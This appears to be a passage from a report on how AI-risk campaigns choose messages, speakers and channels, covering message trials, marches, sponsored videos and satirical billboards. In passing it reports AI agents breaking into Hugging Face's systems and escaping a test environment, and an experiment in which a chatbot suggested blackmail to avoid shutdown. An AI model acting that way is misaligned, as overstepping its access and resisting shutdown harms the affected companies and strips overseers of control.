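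The third explanation looks the most promising, and it may depend more on how easily people can picture a harm than on when the harm arrives. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test of several stories about AI risk. In the most compelling one, a nerve agent designed by an AI killed an identifiable victim. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future. The others came from real news reports. A campaign might therefore get some of the benefit of a near-term message by describing how a future harm affects one person.

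Another explanation is that many people have heard the claim about extinction and don't believe it. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider a catastrophe unlikely. Campaigners who accept the psychological account will change the subject because they think the audience can't take the message in. But if the audience is unconvinced, better evidence or a more credible speaker could help, and changing the subject would be premature.

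### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors pay for projects, it planned to randomly assign people to eight groups, show them different harms from AI, and measure both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition. The researchers already had doubts about warnings of extinction. In an opinion piece for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the organisation observed that Geoffrey Hinton had said he was worried about the end of humanity and that news coverage had then turned to other subjects.

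*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives the main results of a 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about a harm, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder for their prior opinions to shape the analysis.

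This is better evidence than a MaxDiff ranking, because participants were randomly assigned a harm to read about and some of them took action. But the post doesn't explain how the researchers built the index, so a gap of 86 points could reflect a large difference in behaviour or a small one. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that extinction was a seventh as effective as the environment. The petition figure covers the whole sample, so it can't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others. If the trial kept the planned eight groups, each had only about 430 people.

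Research on climate messages suggests that the differences between messages could be small. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by between one and four percentage points. With effects of that size, choosing a better message is worthwhile if a campaign reaches millions of people, but it won't be enough to mobilize an indifferent public.

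Extinction came last in both the trial and the Seismic test, even though the researchers worked very differently. Jobs came first in one and well behind the environment in the other. The studies took place in different countries and compared different harms, which may explain the difference. People may also pick jobs when asked what ought to move them, but then do more about something else.

Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were more willing to act on harms that were happening now and harms to people they felt responsible for. The trial randomly assigned the harms but not the anger, so it can't show whether making people angry would lead them to act. People who were already inclined to sign petitions may get angry more easily.

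The founder's post is less reliable on other points. It reports that Seismic found public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that such concern has held steady at around 60%. The post also contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that drew over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Marching through London in February takes most of a day, while signing a petition takes a minute. The Pennsylvania campaign also had one building to oppose and a local authority that could refuse it, which would help a campaign about any subject.

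### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested one version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (10,800, according to the founder's post). Some participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

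The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Even after reading the headlines, they remained much more concerned about biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity. So a campaign that warns of extinction probably doesn't reduce concern about present harms, at least among people who have just read some headlines.

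Critics can accept this finding and keep most of their complaint. People can worry about two risks at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for inquiries, and money a donor gives to one cause can't go to the other. Merve Hickok's objection was about what policymakers attend to, which an experiment on members of the public can't measure.

The result also gives little support to the opposite strategy, in which groups lead with jobs or children in order to prevent extinction. That strategy depends on concern about near-term harms making people more concerned about extinction, which may not happen even if the two concerns don't compete.

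### What people prefer and what moves them

Seismic asked people which messages would make them act, but people are not very good at predicting this. The climate group Extinction Rebellion found this when it worked with researchers on a field trial in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers showed different advertisements for local climate talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users and counted clicks on the links (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, *Tell don't ask*, 2026; Hinton here is Joshua Hinton, not the AI pioneer). Some advertisements used urgent language to tell people to come, while others politely invited them. The researchers also varied the pictures (LSE, *New insights on how climate movements can use social media*, 2026).

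People said they preferred gentle, polite messages, but urgent ones did better on Facebook. A campaign that relied on a survey would have chosen the weaker advertisement.

The trial compared tones and pictures, so it gives no reason to think that messages about extinction would do better than messages about jobs on Facebook. Many people who click on a link to a talk also don't attend it. The trial does show that a preference test can rank messages in the wrong order. This matters for Seismic's ranking, but rather less for Social Change Lab's, because its participants were shown a real petition.

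Events can also change which message works, and both AI tests took place before the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the first event and reached 681 in the week of the second, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. (Formosa Deportiva is an Argentine site that seems to have reposted another outlet's report, so the figures need some caution.)

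The article also describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action. She became alarmed by both events over the summer and joined Pull the Plug, a British protest group. The group sent her and two others to disrupt a dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. By Seismic's account, the risk of extinction should have been too abstract and frightening to move her.

Still, 681 people is a very small number across 17 countries, and PauseAI's protests in three capitals that week would have brought in some volunteers anyway. The figures fit Social Change Lab's finding about timing quite well, because once AI agents had escaped their test environment, a warning about losing control of AI was partly about something that had already happened. The figures also fit the earlier point about averages, because an organisation that needs a few hundred committed people can use a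 message that most of the public ignores.

Messages that affect a few people very strongly can also be dangerous. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI. He had reportedly posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that violence could look like the lesser evil to a radicalised person who believes superintelligence will kill everyone. One arrest can't establish what caused the attack, and many of the people who cheered it online seemed to be angry at rich executives in general. But a group that tells people everyone may die should, in the same message, give them something lawful and useful to do about it.

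### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI's private briefings, which lead with extinction, have won supporters in several British political parties and done better than the public tests would predict. Even the founder who thinks messages to the public shouldn't open with extinction calls this work critical.

Lawmakers might well respond differently from voters. A briefing lasts much longer than a survey message and lets the listener object. Planning for unlikely disasters is part of a lawmaker's job, but not part of most voters' jobs. A lawmaker also takes less of a risk by joining a list of supporters that already includes colleagues from other parties.

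However, the record doesn't show that extinction is the best message for lawmakers, because nobody has briefed a comparable group about jobs or children with the same persistence. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who refuse. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes the lawmakers as supporting stronger safeguards on advanced AI, a fairly mild position that a politician can hold without wanting an international ban on superintelligence.

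A campaign could conclude that it should talk to lawmakers about extinction and to voters about jobs, but voters also write to lawmakers. A lawmaker who has been warned about extinction and then receives 200 letters about call-centre jobs may reasonably vote for a retraining scheme rather than for measures to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Whether support for one cause carries over to another

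Trippenbach and colleagues hope for what they call a spillover, in which laws against one harm also help with others. If a government responded to deaths linked to chatbots by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, it would have inspectors and powers that it could later use against catastrophic risks. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause. They call a spillover possible but not automatic, and warn that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

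The founder's post adds examples. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about harmful material Instagram had shown her. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act, which covers many platforms and kinds of harm. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, one requiring developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

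The British example shows that a law can come to cover more than the case that prompted it, though the other harms it covered were ones people already recognised. The Californian laws are weaker evidence, because passing two laws in one session doesn't mean that the first helped the second. The second also had its own history, since the governor had vetoed a stronger bill on advanced AI the year before. The founder calls this the least proven part of the argument, which seems right.

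Support for AI regulation that campaigns win by talking about jobs seems especially likely to remain limited to jobs. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* reports a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that asked how strictly governments should regulate AI at work under different conditions. Demand for strict rules was highest when companies cut jobs without making any extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. An industry that promised enough new jobs, or a government that paid for them, could therefore satisfy many of these voters without making AI any safer.

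The same survey is more encouraging for a campaign with modest aims. Majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Such an authority could inspect both hiring systems and dangerous new models.

The case for spillover depends largely on the campaign's ultimate goal. If the goal is testing, audits and a regulator, people worried about jobs or children are already asking for roughly the right thing. But a regulator that inspects chatbots falls far short of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so if the goal is a ban, someone will eventually have to persuade the public about superintelligence itself.

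### Joining the two

PauseAI and Pull the Plug tried to combine the causes at the London march in February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything and had different concerns, including safety, labour, art and democracy, but had all decided that AI should slow down. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of both Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, said that campaigners could discuss AI's present effects and less likely but very serious possibilities without setting one against the other. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that audiences can likewise be concerned about both.

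The march was far bigger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which attracted only a few dozen people. That is some evidence for joining forces, though a second organisation would have brought its own members whatever the message.

A musician and a safety researcher can both call for AI companies to "slow down" while disagreeing about what should happen next. One musician at the march wanted the government to license only worthwhile uses of AI. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI, and an assembly might well decide to protect musicians and let the laboratories carry on. A joint campaign can put off resolving these disagreements only until a government offers to meet one demand and not the others.

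Campaigns about extinction also have to attract the wider public. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all of them white and most of them men. A reporter for Transformer noticed that an AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd behind a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The real signs were more obscure, including one wishing misfortune on computer chips.

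### Whether it is honest to lead with a lesser worry

Suppose a father signs a petition for safety tests on chatbots that children use. The staff of the group that wrote it care about children, but they took their jobs because they think superintelligence may kill everyone. A month later, they email him about banning superintelligence.

One view is that the staff have done nothing wrong. The harm to children is real, and the tests would protect the father's daughter whatever the staff think about superintelligence. In the post, the founder expects that a parent who learns why companies can't make chatbots reliably safe for children will begin to understand the larger problem too. If the father doesn't, he can delete the email. People join any coalition for different reasons, and it is polite to start with what the listener already cares about.

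The opposing view is that the group used him. He lent his name to an organisation whose main goal he might have rejected, and it chose not to mention that goal until it had his address. The same post includes the line "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones", in a passage about people fighting data centres near their homes. Those people could read it, and so could the super PACs that already call campaigners "doomers" and have the money to publicise it widely.

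There is also a practical argument for candour. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, urges people who fear a catastrophe to tell their friends openly, because people learn which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust. If everyone who fears extinction talks about jobs instead, the public will sensibly conclude that hardly anyone fears extinction.

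Vivid stories can also mislead people, even when the group telling them has no other agenda. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues note that reports of a teenager's suicide may make people believe such deaths are more common than they are, and they recommend stories of this kind for raising concern regardless of how common the harm is. A campaign that follows this advice could leave its audience overestimating how common the harm is, even if everything it says is true. It can avoid this by saying how many cases there are, or that the number is unknown.

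Leading with a near-term harm seems honest if the group would want the same remedy even if superintelligence were impossible, and if it mentions its other aims on the page where people sign. The father can then make up his own mind. Some groups can easily meet both conditions. ControlAI could hardly meet the first, since it counts staff time spent on job loss as a failure, so it is right to lead with extinction even if fewer people want to listen.

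## Choosing who speaks and through which channel

Once a campaign has a message, it can buy advertisements, pay a popular video-maker or hold a march. Advertisements let the campaign control every word, but viewers know they were paid for. A video-maker already has her audience's trust, but she also has her own opinions. A march costs little, but anyone who brings a placard can change what it seems to be about.

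### The "Protect What's Human" advertisements

Protect What's Human, FLI's advertising campaign of up to $8 million, began on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin puts initial spending at six or seven figures in each state. The local news site Cardinal & Pine reports a figure of $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina.

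The campaign opened with two 60-second films, "Wisdom" and "Hands". In "Wisdom", which is about childhood, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates "that shaped us", and says that machines cannot raise children. In "Hands", which is about work, the narrator says that tools have always made people faster without replacing them, and that a machine "can't take pride in a hard day's work". The films show children on bicycles, farmers touching wheat and carpenters cutting wood. According to Combs in *'Protect what's human'*, "Hands" closes with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

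The quoted narration doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, although FLI had called for a prohibition on superintelligence only four months earlier. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, was much more alarming in his interview with Cardinal & Pine, warning of risks to the human race and "a year or two" in which to act. He linked children and work by arguing that companies are building AI to replace people, first in their jobs and then as companions, therapists and even lovers. On this view, a message about a carpenter can also be about human control.

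The choice was also practical. Jobs and children had scored highest in Seismic's message test the previous October, and several states were considering laws on privacy, jobs and healthcare. Praising carpenters also made it harder to call the campaigners "doomers". But the message was vague enough that a viewer could see both this campaign and Build American AI's, some of whose advertisements also called on Congress to act, without noticing that they wanted opposite things.

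### Paying online creators

ControlAI's videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The 2025 collaboration it paid for drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a science channel hosted by Hank Green, drew 1.8 million. All three figures are ControlAI's, so they compare one organisation's results with and without someone else's audience. But SciShow has almost 8.5 million subscribers, many of whom would have watched whatever it published that day. The difference in views therefore mostly reflects Green's popularity and is weak evidence of how many viewers cared about the subject.

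Other groups pay for creators' time. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. FLI plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form for media projects. Creators can also reach people the campaigners never meet. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, was born in Kenya and posts on TikTok about AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, many of them from the African diaspora.

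Viewers usually learn about a sponsorship from the creator or from a label. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and then shows a short notice on the video. The US Federal Trade Commission expects people paid to endorse a product to say so clearly. It wrote its guidance for commerce, however, and it is less obvious how the guidance applies to someone paid to discuss an idea. Viewers can't learn from either kind of disclosure whether the sponsor chose the topic, supplied the facts or approved the script.

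The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't report who had the final word on the SciShow script. Green kept his own opinions, telling the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us" and pointing to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with people on several sides, including critics of AI hype. ControlAI paid for an episode on the channel of a man who doubts its main claim, which is awkward for ControlAI but also makes Green look less like a hired spokesman. Build American AI's marketing agencies offered influencers scripts about China. A campaign that wants people to see how its arrangement differs from that could publish its contract, or at least state who wrote and approved the script.

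Critics attacked the sponsor anyway. The video *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* disputes the episode's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, and calls ControlAI's message industry propaganda that distracts from disinformation and accountability. The propaganda charge is weak, since ControlAI wants governments to forbid what the leading companies are trying to build. The objection to the Manhattan Project comparison doesn't depend on who paid for the episode, so ControlAI would have to answer it on its merits.

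Seeking views can also make a campaign less accurate. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel covers AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title led viewers to expect something other than the main result. Sponsors who pay creators by the view encourage more titles like that.

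A creator can lose an audience's trust for reasons unrelated to the campaign. In July 2026 viewers accused Green of using AI to write a video. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) says that he accidentally read aloud AI phrasing he had left in a script. But Scientific American reports that a chatbot had not written the suspicious line, and that Green was troubled by how much he had come to rely on AI earlier in his work. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Green apologised and said he would produce less. The accusation could easily have come at a worse time for a group that had paid him to talk about the dangers of AI.

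### Marches and council meetings

The London march of February 2026 went from OpenAI's office to those of Meta and Google. Its organisers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would in principle. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and gave Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". The organisers' own count is probably closer to the truth, because it is several times lower than the volunteer's even though organisers have an incentive to report a high turnout.

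Disputes over data centres attract similar crowds in much smaller places. In June 2026, more than 300 residents of Pittsburg, California, came to a single council meeting to oppose a data centre that the city had approved two years earlier, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Hundreds show up at Pittsburg City Council meeting opposing data center development* (2026). Pittsburg has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, compared with about nine million in London. In Pennsylvania, hundreds filled a high school auditorium over a proposed campus of 15 data centres that was not on the evening's agenda. Times Leader's *Hundreds gather to oppose data centers, leaders don't have much to say* describes loud jeering. Hundreds more gathered at San Jose's City Hall in October, according to KTVU's *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns*.

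Like the Pennsylvania petitioners, these crowds had local officials to press, while the Londoners were protesting outside offices on a Saturday. But the three hundred Californians can hardly be counted as PauseAI recruits, because the speakers in San Jose talked about noise, the electricity grid and whether the city had told its Spanish- and Vietnamese-speaking residents about its plans.

PauseAI UK claims in *One year of PauseAI UK* that its protests are growing exponentially, doubling in size every seven months. It imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open negotiations on a pause. At that rate, growing from 300 people in February 2026 to a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or almost seven years. A reader similarly objected that this may be too slow, since many of PauseAI's supporters think superintelligence could arrive well before then.

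At the same rate, a march in late November 2026 would draw about 700 people. PauseAI UK marched again that month, from the BBC to Downing Street, according to Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026). Both that report and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* give attendance only as "hundreds", which could mean 300 or 700. Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner in February, called its own march for 5 December. Its sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists blocs for climate, anti-racist, trade union and other groups. The page includes complaints about copyright, surveillance and data centres but doesn't mention extinction.

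Campaigners in the United States have instead spread their protests across many sites. On 20 October 2026 the group Irreplaceable organised a student walkout to "freeze AI", and more than 50 locations were expected to take part, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. One site in New York state drew dozens of students (News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026)). A similar turnout at every site would have brought the total to a few thousand, but nobody seems to have published a count.

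The walkout also showed how little control organisers have over the message. Irreplaceable's publicity, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes AI insiders on the chance that AI kills everyone, but the Florida students talked about surveillance and software that rejects job applicants. The same thing happened in London, where one invited speaker, a lecturer who had won a legal case against Apple over its App Store, hardly mentioned AI.

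Most people hear about a march only through the news. PauseAI UK counts coverage in MIT Technology Review among the results of its February march, and a few hundred people could not have paid to reach that audience. But journalists decide what to report, and they may focus on the funniest placard. Satirical billboards depend on the press in much the same way.

### Scientists, parents and company employees

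Campaigners for a pause often quote scientists. PauseAI's press release for the February march quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a standard AI textbook, as saying that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. The director of PauseAI UK went further and claimed a "scientific consensus" that such systems could be catastrophic. Both men were speaking about systems that nobody has built, so their claims don't contradict The Philadelphia Inquirer's report that most experts find no support for claims of imminent danger. Still, claiming a consensus is risky because a journalist could quickly find a professor to dispute it, and a listener who hears two professors disagree may decide that nobody knows.

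Bereaved parents can speak about harm that has already happened, so they don't have to predict anything. Megan Garcia brought the first US lawsuit against an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She testified before Congress, settled with Google and Character.AI, and endorsed Protect What's Human. She can describe what happened in her own home, and few politicians would want to argue with her about it. Her experience does not make her an authority on whether people could control a superintelligence, and a campaign that asked her to speak about that would be using her grief as evidence for a claim it cannot support.

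Parents who have lost nobody can be persuasive because they have tried the product. In November 2026, families rallied in seven American cities against Google's AI tools in schools. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes Kelly Clancy, a New York mother of three who logged in to her children's school accounts to see what they could access. When her 12-year-old son typed "AI sucks", the chatbot replied that it was there to listen. Another parent could repeat that test the same evening, which nobody can do with a forecast.

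Company employees know things that outsiders do not. In September 2026 campaigners protested outside Downing Street after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, warned of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade (IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026)). Research on persuasion in other fields has long found that people are more credible when they speak against their own interest, which should help employees who criticise the industry. This advantage shrinks if listeners suspect that the warning is good for business, or wonder why the employee still works there.

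Protesters in San Francisco that same week wanted employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Employees who resign are easier to believe, but their knowledge goes out of date. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic's security team in 2022 and now does his own research on how AI systems evade control. He appears in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that has made him well known among people worried about AI. Other employees have stayed and spoken as a group, including those who signed a 2026 letter.

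The evidence on which of these people the public trusts about AI is mostly indirect. The jump in PauseAI's sign-ups when Jacob Coxon resigned suggests that a departing employee can move people who are already half persuaded, but it is unclear whether they responded to him or to what he said. Social Change Lab's finding about harms to people we feel responsible for might mean that parents are effective speakers, or only that children are an effective subject. The reaction to Green's scripts suggests that his viewers value authenticity, but not that they would believe him over a scientist.

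To find out which speaker is most persuasive, researchers would have to give people an identically worded warning from a professor, a mother or an engineer, and give a fourth group the same warning with no named source. The ranking would probably depend on the subject. A mother may well be more persuasive than a professor about chatbots but less so about superintelligence.

### What a remembered message costs

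Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare videos by the minutes people spend watching them. They multiplied views by the length of the video and the share of it that people watch, about 33% on average. They then multiplied by three scores, for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say. Finally, they divided by cost and found that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar bought about 8 unadjusted minutes through YouTube promotion or a Super Bowl advertisement, and would buy 10 if spent on paying people the world's average wage to watch.

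The scores are personal judgements, and the data had errors. One creator replied that his own result should have been 389 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18, because the analysis had undercounted his views roughly tenfold and overstated his costs threefold. He also said people watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts.

A simpler calculation follows a campaign budget of $100,000 through three steps. Chen and Abramovitch put the price of a promoted YouTube view at about 3 cents, for around 15 seconds of watching. The sponsored video in the table gets 1.6 million views, like ControlAI's collaboration, but its $100,000 fee is assumed because the real price isn't public. The streaming price and all the percentages are also assumed.

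| Channel | Cost per view | Viewers who finish (assumed) | Cost per completed view | Finishers who remember the message a week later (assumed) | Cost per person who remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-second YouTube advertisement that viewers can skip | 3 cents | 20% | 15 cents | 5% | $3.00 |
| The same advertisement on a streaming service, where they cannot skip it | 5 cents (assumed) | 90% | 5.6 cents | 5% | $1.11 |
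| Sponsored ten-minute video | 6.25 cents (assumed fee) | 25% | 25 cents | 30% | $0.83 |

The YouTube advertisement is the cheapest per view and the sponsored video the most expensive. The streaming advertisement is the cheapest per person who watches to the end, because most YouTube viewers skip theirs. But per person who remembers the message, the sponsored video is the cheapest and the YouTube advertisement the most expensive. If the $100,000 were spent on the YouTube advertisement, about 33,000 people would remember the message, compared with 90,000 for the streaming advertisement and 120,000 for the sponsored video.

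The last result depends on guesses and could easily change. If only 20% of those who finish the sponsored video remember its message, the cost rises to $1.25 per person and the streaming advertisement becomes cheaper. The advertisement is also cheaper if the creator charges $150,000. A campaign could cheaply replace the guesses with measurements by buying a small amount of each and questioning viewers a week later.

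One person can also account for several views. At 5 cents a showing, FLI's $1.2 million would buy 24 million showings in North Carolina, more than two for each of its roughly 11 million residents, and people who watch a lot of television would see far more than two. The table counts each showing as a new person, so it overstates how many people the advertisements reach. However, people may need to see an advertisement several times before they remember it.

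*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. Measuring what viewers remember has the same problem, and the ranking of channels could change again if they were judged by action. A popular science channel has viewers all over the world, most of whom can't vote where the campaign wants a law. Nearly everyone who saw "Hands" on television in North Carolina could write to a legislator in Raleigh if the campaign told them which bill to mention, and if lobbying rules and the platforms' limits on political advertising allowed the campaign to do so.

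## Using humour and satire

A joke can bring a warning about AI to people who would never choose to read one, and strangers may share it without being paid. But satire can fail in ways that a plain warning can't, because satirists say things they don't believe and leave the audience to work out what they do believe.

### Replacement.AI

Replacement.AI, a fake company, appeared in September 2025 with a website, a YouTube channel and accounts on X and LinkedIn. The local news site SFist reports that the company put up a billboard in Times Square late that month, then two on top of a bar in San Francisco's Castro district and another on Lombard Street. One of the Castro billboards showed a child in bed with robot arms reaching out from underneath. According to its text, the company's AI does your daughter's homework and reads her bedtime stories. The text continued with "Romances her. Deepfakes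 her" and a statement that all this was legal. The other Castro billboard carried a message thanking artists for donating their life's work to the company's AI without pay.

The satirical website Replacement.AI described humans as "Stupid. Smelly. Squishy." and no longer necessary. It advertised a children's chatbot named HUMBERT, after the narrator of *Lolita*, who abuses a girl. Hoodline's *Castro Reels as 'Replacement.AI' Billboards Declare Humans 'No Longer Necessary'* (2025) quotes the product page's claim that HUMBERT prolongs engagement, "even triggering delusion or psychosis". In the site's fictional account, the founder, Dan, started the company because nobody invited him to parties. His Director of Replacement, Faith, had discovered as head of human resources at a multinational that firing people gave her an almost spiritual high.

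Some of the site's most startling lines were real quotations. It quoted Sam Altman as saying that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Landymore points out in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard* that the site also quoted OpenAI telling British lawmakers that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Altman made his remark in 2015, before OpenAI existed. The site should have dated it, because a visitor could easily have taken it for a recent statement by OpenAI's head.

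Visitors who kept reading found a serious request. The Decoder's *A parody website mocks the hype and dangers* says the site asked them to contact their representatives and push for stricter regulation. It provided an auto-filling form, and Broke-Ass Stuart (2025), a San Francisco culture site, reports that a language model helped people write the complaint. Elsewhere, the parody site invited visitors to beg for a place in the company's bunker by recording a video about why humans deserve to be replaced. Visitors therefore had to work out which request was sincere.

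### From noticing the joke to acting on it

The Castro billboard campaign succeeds only if a passer-by notices the board, understands that the company is a joke, connects the joke to something real companies do, and then acts.

Humour helps most with getting passers-by to notice a billboard when they have plenty of others to ignore. Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026) reports that billboard revenue in San Francisco grew by around 30% between 2023 and 2025, and that many AI companies deliberately write advertisements that only engineers will understand, such as "Own Your Nines". A campaign image of robot arms under a child's bed is much easier to understand.

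Getting people to understand the satire is harder. The name HUMBERT is a clue only for people who know the novel, and the board's only other clue is that it goes too far. An explanation in small print is easy to miss. In the summer of 2026, a San Franciscan named Bryant put up a billboard for ChatTJB, a chatbot "powered by AI", but he answers users' questions himself. An asterisk explained that AI stood for "average individual". When Bryant posted a photograph of the billboard, a tree branch was covering part of the explanation, according to Fortune (2026).

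Once a passer-by realises that the company is fake, she still has to work out that real companies do something similar. The real quotations could have helped her, but they were on the campaign's website rather than the board. The boards became famous when the influencer Matt Bernstein posted a photograph of one, which other people then shared on Reddit and elsewhere. This publicity cost the campaign nothing extra, but many people online also saw the board without the website that explained it.

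The evidence shows only that Replacement.AI won attention in at least two cities and several national publications. To act on its billboards, a person has to type in a web address, find the right form and send it. Nobody has published how many people did so, or whether any lawmaker changed position. There also seems to be no survey of people who saw the billboards.

Satire can also make a familiar claim sound strange by removing the polite words around it. The satirical site Replacement.AI says its company is building machines "better than you at every task". OpenAI's charter defines its goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone who laughs at the joke and later reads the charter may notice that the satirists exaggerated only a little.

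A joke of this kind accepts the industry's claims about what its machines can do and mocks only its plans for them. That suits people who fear extinction, since people are unlikely to worry about losing control of a machine they think is useless. Other satirists mock the machines. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation funded Artificial Life Coach, an online performance about the limits of AI tools and the harm they do to vulnerable people (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). A campaign that shared both kinds of joke would tell its followers both that AI is about to replace them and that it doesn't work.

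The way satirists make a joke can also undercut it. A spoof advertisement that went viral in March 2026 showed people powering the machines that had taken their jobs. Aged, heavyset versions of Elon Musk, Altman and Jeff Bezos promoted the idea. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that AiCandy, a Belgian video agency, made the billionaires' likenesses with AI. Some viewers must have been impressed mainly by the fakes.

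### The real advertisements that looked like satire

Many people took Replacement.AI for a real company. Landymore writes that the joke was lost on many Reddit users and doesn't blame them. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* describes a Reddit discussion in which one user complained, "Nobody recognizes this is satire." Nobody counted how many passers-by made the mistake, and confused or outraged people are more likely to comment than amused ones. But the mistake was reasonable, because a real company had been saying much the same thing for a year.

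In late 2024 the start-up Artisan covered San Francisco with billboards reading "Stop Hiring Humans". Others promised that its "Artisans" would not come to work hungover or complain about work-life balance. According to Gizmodo, these products are software that helps with sales and customer service. Creative Bloq's *'Anti-human' pro-AI billboards spark public outrage (but that's the point)* quotes an interview in which Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, conceded that the advertisements were "somewhat dystopian, but so is AI". In 2026, when the slogan was also in New York, he said the belief behind it was "more careful than three words on a wall" and that he wanted to automate tedious work, according to Business Today's *'Not the abundance era we were promised'*. IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* reports that Artisan itself had 35 employees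 and was looking for 22 more.

Artisan did not need most people to like its slogan. Broke-Ass Stuart says that public reaction was almost entirely negative but that searches for the company's name rose sharply, and Creative Bloq credits the provocation with helping the company grow. A firm that sells sales software needs only a small number of managers to remember its name, and angry strangers spread the name for free. An AI risk campaign needs to change the public's minds, so its organisers learn very little from counting how many people were angry.

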